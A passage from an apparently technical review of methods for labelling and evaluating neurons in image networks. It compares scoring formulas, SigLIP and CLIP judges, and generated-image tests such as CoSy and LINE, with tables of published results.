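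These answer keys have their own weakness, because they often rely on a model to detect the planted concept. Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that Grounded DINO and SAM could consistently find every concept they used. This makes the key more reliable but excludes concepts that such models have trouble detecting. For most of Li and colleagues' classifiers, the attribute detector is SigLIP, with prompts such as "a red bus". Image-text models often match colours to the wrong objects, so SigLIP might count a blue bus next to a red car as a red bus. The classifier would then respond to buses near something red, but the answer key would still be "red bus", so a labeller that described this behaviour accurately would score lower than one that wrote "red bus".

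Using SigLIP to score labels for these classifiers would make the problem worse, because its errors would affect both the activations and the scores. Such artificial neurons are useful for comparing labellers, but they can't validate a judge that resembles the detector inside them.

Human annotations avoid this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues compare scoring formulas on neurons whose function is known, including linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen concept from a network's activations. If people annotated the training images for that concept, the probe's correct label doesn't depend on an image-text model. However, someone has to annotate the images, and the probe may learn something that often appears with the concept instead of the concept itself.

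### From output neurons to hidden ones

Researchers most want to label the hidden neurons inside a network. Output neurons represent ImageNet classes, which people had already named, and CLIP recognises most of them. Hidden neurons may instead respond to an edge, a patch of blue or a white background, and CLIP-Dissect made several of its known mistakes on neurons like these. Artificial neurons can reproduce only some of these cases. Shaham and colleagues note that their detectors can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

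CLIP-Dissect's formula may also suit the output layer better than hidden layers. It lowers the score of words that fit many neurons in a layer, which helps when each class name belongs to exactly one neuron. In a hidden layer, several neurons may respond to the same thing, or one neuron may respond to several things.

MILANNOTATIONS contains people's descriptions of hidden neurons, but text similarity to these descriptions is not a reliable measure of a label's accuracy. When Bai and colleagues compared labels with the descriptions, giving every neuron the label "depictions" produced a higher similarity score than any real labelling method. They suspect that people's descriptions of the same neuron vary so much that a vague word comes closest on average.

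Oikarinen and Weng tried to use the known output classes to test labels for neurons in ResNet-50's last hidden layer. For each photograph, they took the neuron that contributed most to the predicted class and guessed the class from that neuron's label. CLIP-Dissect's labels led to the right class for 10.28% of photographs, Network Dissection's for 3.36% and MILAN's for 2.31%. All three results are well above the 0.1% expected by chance, so the labels carry some information. But a neuron can contribute to a class without representing it, and a correct label such as "stripes" might lead to the wrong striped animal. The figures can therefore rank the methods, but they don't measure the share of labels that are correct.

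Shaham and colleagues used a different external standard, the accuracy of a classifier. They trained a network on generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and tested it on pictures with the pairings changed. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the last hidden layer and kept 22 that it judged to respond to one breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 was right on 83.7% of the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. This accuracy was measured without a model's ratings, so it is good evidence that MAIA's judgements about these neurons were useful. However, the conditions were favourable, because there were only four breeds and five kinds of background, and MAIA's image generator was a slightly newer version of the one that made the dataset.

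Rankings from output neurons may not carry over to hidden ones. On output neurons, CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect under both text encoders, but Bai and colleagues considered that comparison unfair and left CLIP-Dissect out of their own test, because its vocabulary can contain the class name or a close synonym. On hidden neurons, which have no class name to match, their paid raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect. Neither result proves which method describes hidden neurons better, because the raters saw only the ten most strongly activating images and CLIP-Dissect's higher score came from output neurons.

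## Scores computed by a second image-text model

Most hidden neurons have no class name or planted function to check a label against, so researchers often score the label with a second image-text model. The usual measure is the simulation correlation, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced for image networks in *Linear Explanations*, adapting a 2023 method by Bills and colleagues for language models. The score can mislead if either the formula or the second model is bad, and researchers need to test for each fault separately.

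### How simulation correlation works

If a label is right, it should be possible to predict the neuron's activation on a new image from the label alone. The judge makes this prediction without access to the neuron. For each image x and concept c, SigLIP estimates the probability that the concept is present:

P(c | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (s(x, c) + β)))

s is the cosine similarity, and α and β are the two constants, calibrated on ImageNet in the same way as for Linear Explanations. If the label is a weighted sum of concepts, the predicted activation is the same weighted sum of these probabilities. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For ImageNet networks, Oikarinen and Weng calculated it on 10,000 photographs held out when fitting Linear Explanations.

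Take the spider-web neuron again, with invented estimates from the judge:

| Image | Activation | P("web") | P("spider") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in its web | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Web covered in dew | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Spider on a leaf | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

"Web" scores almost 1.00 and "spider" −0.45. The spider on the leaf, which CLIP-Dissect ignored, now counts heavily against "spider".

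Oikarinen and Weng set three requirements for a judge. It must accept any concept in words, its estimates should resemble a person's, and it should be a different model from the labeller. If one model both wrote and scored the labels, they warn, it could misapply a concept when labelling a neuron and then give the label a high score because of the same error. They therefore used one SigLIP model to fit labels and a larger one to score them. This protects against errors specific to one model, but not against errors common to the SigLIP family.

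### Testing the formula

The six-picture example, with a neuron that fires only on pets, also shows that a bad formula can give a wrong label a perfect score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues score the possible labels by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU). Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. It gives "animal" a perfect 1 because all three pets are animals, although the label is too broad. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron. It gives a perfect 1 to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU puts "pet" alone in first place.

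They turned this into two tests that apply to any formula. Both start with a concept vector that fits the neuron well. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive marks at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false marks as there are true ones, as if the label were too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A formula passes if the score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons in each test, with both real and idealised neurons.

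An idealised neuron fires on exactly the 50 images of one class in a set of 50,000 images. The correct label scores 1 by every formula below, and the table shows the score after each kind of damage.

| Formula | Half the marks missing | 50 false marks added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | Fails |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | Fails |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | Fails |
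| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |

AUC is the probability that an activating image has a higher concept value than a non-activating one, with ties counting half. The mean activation difference is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is traced by varying the threshold for counting a concept as present.

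AUC and the mean activation difference fail because most concepts are rare. The 50 false marks fall among 49,950 images that don't activate the neuron, so they count as an error of only about 0.1% in AUC. If a tenth of the images contained the concept, the same formula would clearly detect the damage. IoU excludes images that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, so rarity doesn't affect it.

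The results on real neurons, from image and language models, were similar. Adding false marks lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons, but AUC for only 59% and recall for none. Of the 18 formulas tested, only the five marked in the table passed. The same five passed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random damage with broader and narrower categories from a dictionary of word meanings.

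Correlation loses this advantage if the images are badly chosen. To limit the computation the judge needs, studies of language models often take half of their examples from a neuron's strongest activations and the rest at random. With that sampling, false marks lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons. A large multimodal model that scores a small sample of images could have the same problem. SigLIP can avoid it because scoring one more label on the full set of images takes very little computation.

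Cosine similarity passes both tests, but it is sensitive to adding a constant to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of neurons trained to detect bird attributes, a measure of how well cosine similarity separated right labels from wrong ones fell from 0.90 to 0.04, even though the neurons still distinguished images exactly as before. The change had no effect on Pearson's correlation, which subtracts the average first.

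### Testing the judge

Both tests used concept vectors from annotations or other known answers and corrupted them at random. A judge's errors can be systematic and correlate with the neuron's activations, so passing the tests is not evidence that SigLIP produces good concept vectors.

A less prominent experiment in the same paper does test SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues took the 1,000 output neurons of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and scored every neuron against every class name, once with concept vectors from ImageNet's labels and once with vectors from SigLIP. The neurons, images and formula stayed the same, so any difference comes from the judge. They then repeated the comparison after adding about 400 artificial neurons for broader categories, along with the names of those categories.

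The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for distinguishing correct neuron-label pairs from incorrect ones. The area is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair.

| Formula and candidates | Vectors from dataset labels | Vectors from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 1,000 classes | 0.9998 | 0.9739 |
| Correlation, with broader categories | 0.9399 | 0.7027 |
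| AUPRC, 1,000 classes | 0.9989 | 0.9866 |
| AUPRC, with broader categories | 0.8839 | 0.7511 |

SigLIP is an excellent judge when the candidates are distinct classes, but it is much worse when it must also choose between, for example, a breed and a wider group of dogs. The test conditions favoured SigLIP, because the two constants in its formula had been fitted to the same kinds of category. Labelling a hidden neuron often requires this choice between a narrow and a broad label. The labels also include textures and parts, which image-text models handle less well.

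The results also show that the formula and the judge must be chosen together. Correlation was the better formula with accurate vectors, but AUPRC was better with SigLIP's. Recall changed even more. With the broader categories included, it scored 0.08 with the dataset's labels and 0.58 with SigLIP's estimates. This is probably because SigLIP wrongly gives very broad terms lower probabilities than specific ones, which hides a flaw in the formula by breaking the tie between "animal" and "dog".

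### How SigLIP ranks the methods

Oikarinen and colleagues used simulation correlation to decide which labelling methods to include in their crowd-sourced study. The table shows the average score of single-concept labels for late-layer neurons of two ImageNet networks. Another method, INVERT, uses AUC to choose among a dataset's own labels.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, fitted with SigLIP | 0.2413 | 0.2968 |
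| CLIP-Dissect | 0.1904 | 0.1849 |
| INVERT | 0.1867 | 0.1343 |
| Linear Explanations, fitted with dataset labels | 0.1793 | 0.2704 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.1534 | 0.1049 |
| MAIA | 0.1396 | 0.1497 |
| Network Dissection | 0.1242 | 0.0335 |
| MILAN | 0.0920 | 0.0194 |

Only one of the two versions of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose labels. The other, which is fitted with dataset labels, still beats every other method by a wide margin on ViT-B/16. Shared errors between labeller and judge can't explain that lead, so fitting the full range of activations probably produces better labels on that network. On ResNet-50, the version fitted with dataset labels falls behind CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The method's first place on ResNet-50 therefore depends on SigLIP, either because SigLIP helps it find better labels or because the judge favours labels that a SigLIP model chose.

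Raters in a crowd-sourced study also ranked the SigLIP version first, but the study left out the version fitted with dataset labels, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two versions people would confirm.

It is also unclear how different the labeller and judge were. The study's appendix names a single SigLIP model for all methods with "SigLIP guidance", which Oikarinen and Weng had used only as the judge. Taken literally, this means the same model chose and scored the labels. However, the longer version of the ViT-B/16 labels scored 0.3489, exactly as in the 2024 paper, which suggests that the researchers reused labels from the smaller model.

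### What happens when the judge changes

Oikarinen and Weng were aware of the problem and repeated their evaluation with a CLIP model as the judge. These scores are for ResNet-50. The labels from Linear Explanations contain between four and five concepts on average.

| Method | SigLIP as judge | CLIP as judge | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, fitted with SigLIP | 0.3772 | 0.2961 | 22% |
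| Linear Explanations, fitted with dataset labels | 0.2924 | 0.2545 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.1871 | 0.1725 | 8% |
| Network Dissection | 0.1242 | 0.1003 | 19% |
| MILAN | 0.0920 | 0.0789 | 14% |

Every score fell, probably because this CLIP model is a weaker judge. But the method fitted with SigLIP lost the most, and CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels with CLIP, lost the least. The same was true for a ResNet-18 trained on scene photographs, where their scores fell by 28% and 12%. We would expect this pattern if judges give higher scores to labels chosen with models from their own family. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Network Dissection, which uses neither model, lost almost as much on ResNet-50.

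Linear Explanations fitted with SigLIP remained first, but its lead over the version fitted with dataset labels shrank by half, from 0.085 to 0.042. On the scene network, the lead shrank by two thirds. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a related judge boosts the method's score, but that the method is still the best. The numbers fit both conclusions, but the second is less secure because CLIP was also trained on web captions and may share some of SigLIP's errors.

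The SigLIP version also had a larger vocabulary of 8,438 concepts, while the version fitted with dataset labels had only ImageNet's class names and broader categories. This explains less than half of the SigLIP version's lead. When Oikarinen and Weng restricted it to the 1,000 class names, it still scored 0.3378, compared with 0.2924 for the version fitted with dataset labels. The rest could be favouritism, but it could also be because ImageNet's labels are incomplete. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, plus the broader categories above it, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa may be labelled only as a dog, while SigLIP can detect the sofa as well.

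One more measurement would help to separate these explanations. Oikarinen and Weng also fitted labels with CLIP and scored them with SigLIP, which gave 0.3243. They therefore report three of the four combinations of labeller and judge:

| Model used for fitting | SigLIP as judge | CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.3772 | 0.2961 |
| CLIP | 0.3243 | Not reported |

If neither judge favoured labels from its own family, changing the judge should lower the scores of both sets of labels by about the same amount, 0.081. The missing score would then be about 0.243. A much higher score would mean that labels gain from a related judge, and its difference from 0.243 would estimate how much.

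### What a low score means

Even the best method averages well below 0.5. Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons: the neurons may have no simple description, the labels may be poor, or the judge may be poor. They believe the neurons are a large part of the problem, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

SigLIP's reliability as a judge is a particular concern in early layers. In the first block of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels score 0.067, compared with 0.187 in the last. A correct label such as "blue" could get a low score there because SigLIP's single estimate for the whole image doesn't reflect how much of the picture is blue. A correct label can also lose points because its wording is unfamiliar. Linear Explanations fitted with dataset labels sometimes uses terms such as "leporid" (a rabbit or hare), which SigLIP may not connect with the right images.

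Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether the predictions were good enough to replace the neuron. They put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and measured how much its loss changed on each image:

ablation score = 1 − Σ |loss with predictions − original loss| / Σ |loss with the neuron's average − original loss|

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Linear Explanations reached 0.073 with SigLIP and 0.043 with dataset labels, while CLIP-Dissect reached 0.022. Even the best labels recover only a small part of what the neuron contributes. This test measures an effect on the network instead of a correlation, but the predictions still come from SigLIP, so it is not an independent check of whether the label is right.

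### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues also ranked methods with SigLIP, on 200 units from each of four models. Linear Explanations, whose objective is close to what this score measures, came first on all four. With the standard vocabulary, it led the next method by 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points. It stayed first when they added labels from a captioning model, but their own method did better on generated images.

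Their definition of simulation correlation applies the sigmoid function directly to the cosine similarity, without the original's two fitted constants, and this affects what scores well. Suppose the similarity is 0.15 for an image with a carton, 0.06 for a warehouse without one and 0.02 for a beach. The concept values are then 0.537, 0.515 and 0.505. With constants chosen for illustration (α = 100, β = −0.12), they would be 0.95, 0.002 and nearly 0.

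In the original version, the warehouse and the beach both count as images without a carton. In the other version, the gap between the warehouse and the beach is almost a third of the gap between the carton and the beach. A label can therefore gain more from an object's typical surroundings, which image-text models already tend to confuse with the object. Scores from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same method.

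Simulation correlation is more trustworthy when researchers use it to compare two versions of one labeller. Bouanani and colleagues did this to test whether comparison images help InternVL propose labels. Scores rose significantly for all but one of the InternVL models tested, and by more than 18% for one of the largest. If SigLIP gives inflated scores to InternVL's style of description, it does so for both versions, so most of that bias cancels out. Some bias could remain because CLIP selected the comparison images. The new labels may have improved most on distinctions that CLIP and SigLIP both make easily.

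### A case without a second check: skin lesions

Researchers have fewer ways to test a judge on specialised images. Bouanani and colleagues studied WhyLesion-CLIP, an image-text model for skin lesions, using photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's late layers and labelled 64 of its features. The basic set of labels was the collection's eight diagnoses. GPT-5.2 proposed more labels from each feature's top-activating images, either alone or with comparison images.

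DermLIP, another image-text model for dermatology, scored the results. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator for this field, so simulation correlation with DermLIP was their only measure of accuracy. They report no human ratings. The scores below are percentages, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

| Method | Eight diagnoses | With labels from top images | With labels from top and comparison images |
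|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |

Bouanani and colleagues report that labels proposed with comparison images raised the scores by 35% on average. This figure is the mean of five percentage gains, so the methods with the lowest starting scores influence it most. The γ = 1 version gained 77%, while CLIP-Dissect, which started highest, gained 6%. The method with the highest final score leads CLIP-Dissect by 2.4 points, about one standard error, so the order at the top is uncertain.

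In CLIP-Dissect's row, the method gave 57 of the 64 features one of GPT-5.2's labels instead of a diagnosis when it used the largest vocabulary, yet the average score rose by only 1.4 points. The diagnoses may have described the features nearly as well as the new labels did, or DermLIP may be unable to reliably tell a good description from a poor one. The scores are compatible with both explanations, which have very different consequences for anyone who wants to use the labels.

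Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", a type of magnified photograph of hair and scalp. The comparison images had been taken in the same way, so the technique alone couldn't explain the activations. Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled the feature "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. If correct, this label is more useful because it describes something on the body rather than a way of taking pictures. But GPT-5.2 proposed the label, WhyLesion-CLIP helped to select it, and DermLIP scored it. If all three models made the same mistake about these photographs, the experiment would not reveal it.

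Linear Explanations scored lowest in the final column, although it had scored highest on every set of everyday photographs. Bouanani and colleagues suggest that its settings were poorly tuned and that the features were active on too few images. A method can therefore score poorly even when its objective is close to the judge's measure.

Researchers could partly check DermLIP's scores against ISIC's existing annotations, which record the diagnosis for each image. They would score the eight diagnosis labels with both the annotations and DermLIP, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with ImageNet's labels and SigLIP. A large difference between the two sets of scores would suggest that DermLIP may be an unreliable judge. For other labels, such as "nail streaks", a dermatologist would have to mark a sample of images.

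### Adjusting CLIP's scores to the network

A different response is to let the network under study correct the image-text model. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, do this for directions in a layer, which are combinations of neurons. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP scores every concept at each position of a grid laid over the image, with a small red circle to mark the position. This gives a matrix S with one column per concept. The method then looks for a matrix W, with no negative entries, that best reproduces the network's activations A:

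A ≈ S · Wᵀ

Each column of W is the direction for one named concept. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and calculates new concept scores from the network's activations, without using CLIP's scores for that image. Akash and colleagues report that the scores were fairly even across concepts at first and spread out after this adjustment. They conclude that the network, not CLIP, determines which concepts remain important.

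They also tested whether the concepts matter to the classifier. On 500 ImageNet classes, their method scored 0.902 on a measure of how much the prediction worsens when the top concepts are removed. The score dropped to 0.507 when the method learned S from the activations instead of taking it from CLIP. CLIP's scores therefore help find directions the classifier relies on.

This is good evidence about the directions but not about their names. Suppose CLIP's scores for "carton" are high where there are cats. The method will then learn the network's cat direction and label it "carton". The adjusted scores will follow that direction accurately, and removing the direction will harm the prediction if the classifier relies on cats. Swapping two concepts' names after the fit would change none of these results.

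The same limit applies to the method's medical test on photographs of the retina, which used BiomedCLIP instead of CLIP. The method's removal score was 0.954, well above the best rival's 0.863. This supports the claim that the classifier uses these directions, but an eye specialist would still need to check whether a direction named "drusen-like structures" responds to drusen, the yellow deposits typical of macular degeneration.

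The adjusted scores also cannot replace SigLIP's estimates in a simulation correlation. They are calculated from the network's own activations, so they could correlate strongly with a neuron even if the concept's name were wrong.

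## Tests with generated and edited images

A SigLIP judge estimates whether each photograph contains the labelled concept, so it can err on the same photographs as the labeller. Researchers can avoid this step by generating images from the label and checking whether the neuron responds to them. No model then has to detect the concept in a photograph, such as a carton underneath a cat. But the generator still has to depict the concept correctly, and its images have to cover the range of things that the label covers.

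### How CoSy scores a label

The best-known test of this kind is *CoSy*, short for "concept synthesis". First, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the label. Researchers then run these pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the network's own dataset. Finally, two formulas compare the neuron's activations b₁, …, bₘ on the generated pictures with its activations a₁, …, aₙ on the control photographs:

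AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n · m)

MAD = (mean(b) − mean(a)) / sd(a)

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph. It is 1 if every generated picture activates the neuron more than every control photograph, and about 0.5 if the label is unrelated to the neuron. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the mean activation for the generated pictures minus the mean for the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the control photographs average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the generated pictures average 0.7, MAD is 5. Two labels can both have an AUC of 1 but differ in MAD.

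The researchers checked the method on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet networks, using the neurons' class names as the correct labels. The true names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and an average MAD of 6.5 to 13.1. Randomly chosen class names had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49 and a MAD close to zero. The neurons responded slightly more to generated pictures of their class than to real photographs of it, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Changing the generator's random seed made almost no difference.

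This check is easy to pass because a random class name is usually far from correct. A score that separates "coffee mug" from "submarine" may still fail to separate "spider web" from "spider", and labellers tend to make near misses like the latter. Scores for single neurons are also noisy. The AUC of random names had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23, so an AUC of 0.7 for one neuron is weak evidence for its label.

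### What the benchmark found

*CoSy* then compared three labellers on hidden neurons, using 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each network. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
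| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT chooses labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage here. CLIP-Dissect scored better than INVERT by MAD on all four convolutional networks. CLIP-Dissect's high scores are evidence against the worst version of the circularity problem. It used CLIP to choose the labels from photographs, and the neurons then responded to new pictures that no image-text model had to interpret. Most of the labels must therefore name something that activates the neuron.

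MILAN's scores are harder to interpret because it often produces labels that an image generator can't draw well, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". "Nothing" is a useless label, but "white areas" could be correct for a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, and it would still get a low score if the generator drew the wrong thing.

### How much the generator depends on CLIP

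CoSy used CLIP to choose its image generator and prompt, so CLIP influenced the test before it began. CoSy generated images of 50 ImageNet classes with two generators and five prompts, then used CLIP's image encoder to measure their similarity to real photographs. SDXL with the close-up prompt scored highest, at 0.72, while "a painting of" scored 0.64.

An appendix adds two more measures. LPIPS compares images through a different network, VGG. On this measure, SDXL scored at least as well as its rival for every prompt, but the scores hardly differed between prompts. The other measure, Euclidean distance, is probably not a separate check on CLIP, because its values look more like distances between CLIP vectors, although the paper describes it as a comparison of pixels. Two vectors of length r with cosine similarity s are r · √(2(1 − s)) apart. With r = 10.3, similarities of 0.70 and 0.64 give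 distances of 7.98 and 8.74, and the paper reports 8.00 and 8.74.

The choice of prompt matters little in practice, since correct class names score almost perfectly with the prompt that CLIP preferred. The generator's own dependence on CLIP models is more serious. SDXL passes each prompt through two text encoders, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L and the larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, and generates the image from their combined output (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). Two earlier versions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, each use a single encoder, also from CLIP or OpenCLIP.

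However, SDXL uses only the text half of CLIP, and the judge's error in the ten-image example was about images, since it missed cartons that had cats in them. Presumably, SDXL could draw a carton, the neuron would respond, and "carton" would score higher than "cat". The test would fail only if the generator had a matching bias, such as adding cats when the prompt mentions only a carton.

Errors about text do carry over. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, searched for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder represents almost identically but a separate language model rates as different. GPT-4 sorted the pairs into 14 types of failure, including negation, numbers, spatial relations and quantity words, and wrote new pairs of each type. One example is "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books".

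Tong and colleagues then gave 100 new sentence pairs to four image generators, including SDXL. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each pair. For 80% of the pairs, at least one picture failed to match its sentence, compared with 20% for pairs produced by the same procedure from random sentences. The generators failed more often when the two sentences had higher CLIP similarity.

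CLIP and SigLIP also misjudge most of these labels when scoring photographs. For the neuron that responds to a red coat without a spaniel snout, a generator that ignores "without" will draw the snout, the neuron will stay inactive, and the correct label will get a low score. A SigLIP judge may misread the same word, so agreement between the two tests is weak evidence about labels of this kind.

Switching to a generator with a different text encoder may not prevent these errors. Tong and colleagues also tried 27 of their inputs on DeepFloyd, which uses the text encoder T5, and on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. About 70% failed on each. The inputs came from figures in an earlier version of the paper, so they were probably striking cases, and the study reports no failure rate for ordinary prompts on either system. Still, the result suggests that some of the errors are not specific to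 CLIP. All of these generators date from 2022 or 2023, and newer ones may do better, although researchers still use SDXL to score labels.

### Why labels that are too specific do well

CoSy's concept vector would be incomplete even if the image generator were perfect. The method in effect assigns 1 to every generated image and 0 to every control photograph, whatever the photograph shows. It does not test whether the neuron also responds to things the label leaves out.

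Suppose a neuron responds equally to all birds and to nothing else, and 6% of the control photographs show birds. If SDXL draws 50 herons and the neuron responds to all of them, each drawing activates it more than the 94% of control photographs without a bird, so "heron" gets an AUC of 0.94. The correct label, "bird", can score no higher, and its AUC drops to 0.85 if five of its 50 drawings show a distant flock that the neuron misses. The sparrows and eagles in the control set should count against "heron", but they lower both labels' scores by the same amount.

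CoSy's AUC swaps the roles of activation and concept in the AUC discussed earlier, and it does badly on the missing-labels test. In one experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, removing half of the positive marks lowered this AUC for only 41.5% of neurons. MAD has the same weakness.

Broad labels have a further disadvantage if the generator draws only a narrow range of examples. *CoSy* generated pictures for "ladybug" and "pug", then for broader and broader categories up to "entity", and found that the pictures did not become more varied. Although based on only two starting points, this suggests that 50 pictures of an "animal" may cover a small part of what the word means. SDXL also tends to centre the object, because Podell and colleagues set it up that way, and CoSy's usual prompt asks for a close-up. Centred close-ups help to separate an object from its surroundings, but they are a poor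 test of a neuron that responds to small or distant things.

The problem is probably worst in early layers. A neuron that detects blue will respond to generated pictures of snorkelling because they are full of blue water, so the label "snorkelling" may get a high score. *CoSy* reports that CLIP-Dissect and INVERT keep fairly high scores in the early layers of ResNet-18, but in its examples from those layers, methods give complex labels to neurons that detect simple patterns. Pictures of other blue things would expose the mistake, but CoSy would not normally generate them unless some method proposed the label "blue".

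Bouanani and colleagues use a related score called diffusion mean activation (DMA):

DMA = mean(b) / (highest activation in the probing set)

A DMA of 1 would mean that the generated pictures activate the neuron, on average, as much as its strongest image does. For ResNet-50 with the standard vocabulary, Contrastive Semantic Projection, which subtracts what a neuron's top images share with similar but weakly activating ones, reached a DMA of 34.4%, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 31.0% for Linear Explanations. DMA has no control set, so a neuron that responds to almost everything could get a high score with almost any label. The researchers therefore also computed an AUC against 500 random photographs, on which Contrastive Semantic Projection and Linear Explanations tied at an average of 0.87. Linear Explanations scored highest on SigLIP correlation, which covers the full range of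 activations.

One ResNet-50 neuron shows why the two kinds of measure can disagree. Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled it "thatch palm", while Linear Explanations labelled it "palm". Generated pictures of thatch palms can confirm that the neuron responds to them, but "palm" is the better label if the neuron also responds to other palms. A more specific label doesn't always get a higher DMA, however. For a neuron that responds to groups of trees, "cedar of Lebanon" scored 0.07 and "natural forest setting" scored 0.25.

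### LINE: choosing labels by the same measure

LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated pictures to find the label. It starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and measures how strongly photographs of each class activate the neuron. The five best names and five random ones form the initial scoreboard, and SDXL generates pictures of each so that their scores are comparable with later ones. The language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the scoreboard to generate a new label. SDXL generates five pictures of it, with varied camera angles and lighting, and the label's score is the neuron's mean activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model generates one more label that summarises the best three, and LINE selects the label with the highest score.

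For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the scoreboard began with the class names "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the final label. The summary label, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. If the neuron responds to both pool tables and weightlifting, the final label describes only half of its function. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search can follow one function of a neuron and neglect the others.

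On CoSy, LINE reached an AUC of 0.97 for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.88 for INVERT, 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. Part of this lead comes from differences in vocabulary. CoSy had added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's word list, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them, although LINE itself starts from ImageNet's class names. With the class names included, CLIP-Dissect had reached 0.95 in CoSy's own benchmark, on a different sample of neurons.

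The larger problem is that LINE optimises almost exactly what CoSy measures. LINE picks the label with the highest mean(b). For a given neuron, MAD subtracts a constant from mean(b) and divides by another constant, since the control photographs are the same for every label. DMA only divides by a constant. Given the same images, all three rank the labels in the same order. CoSy generates new images, so it can reveal that a label won because its five images happened to activate the neuron strongly. But LINE chose the label under the same conditions, so CoSy can't reveal that SDXL depicts the label wrongly or that the label is too narrow.

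Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for part of this overlap by running LINE with a different generator, FLUX, while CoSy kept using SDXL. LINE's average AUC across six networks fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the 0.84 of CLIP-Dissect, the best competing method, so the shared generator accounts for only a small part of LINE's lead. But LINE with FLUX still searches for labels whose pictures activate the neuron as much as possible, so its objective still overlaps with CoSy's.

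SigLIP correlation is a better check because it uses real photographs and the full range of activations. The table also includes a version of LINE that stops at the initial scoreboard, before the language model proposes anything.

| Network | AUC, initial scoreboard | AUC, full LINE | Correlation, initial scoreboard | Correlation, full LINE | Correlation, Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
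| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
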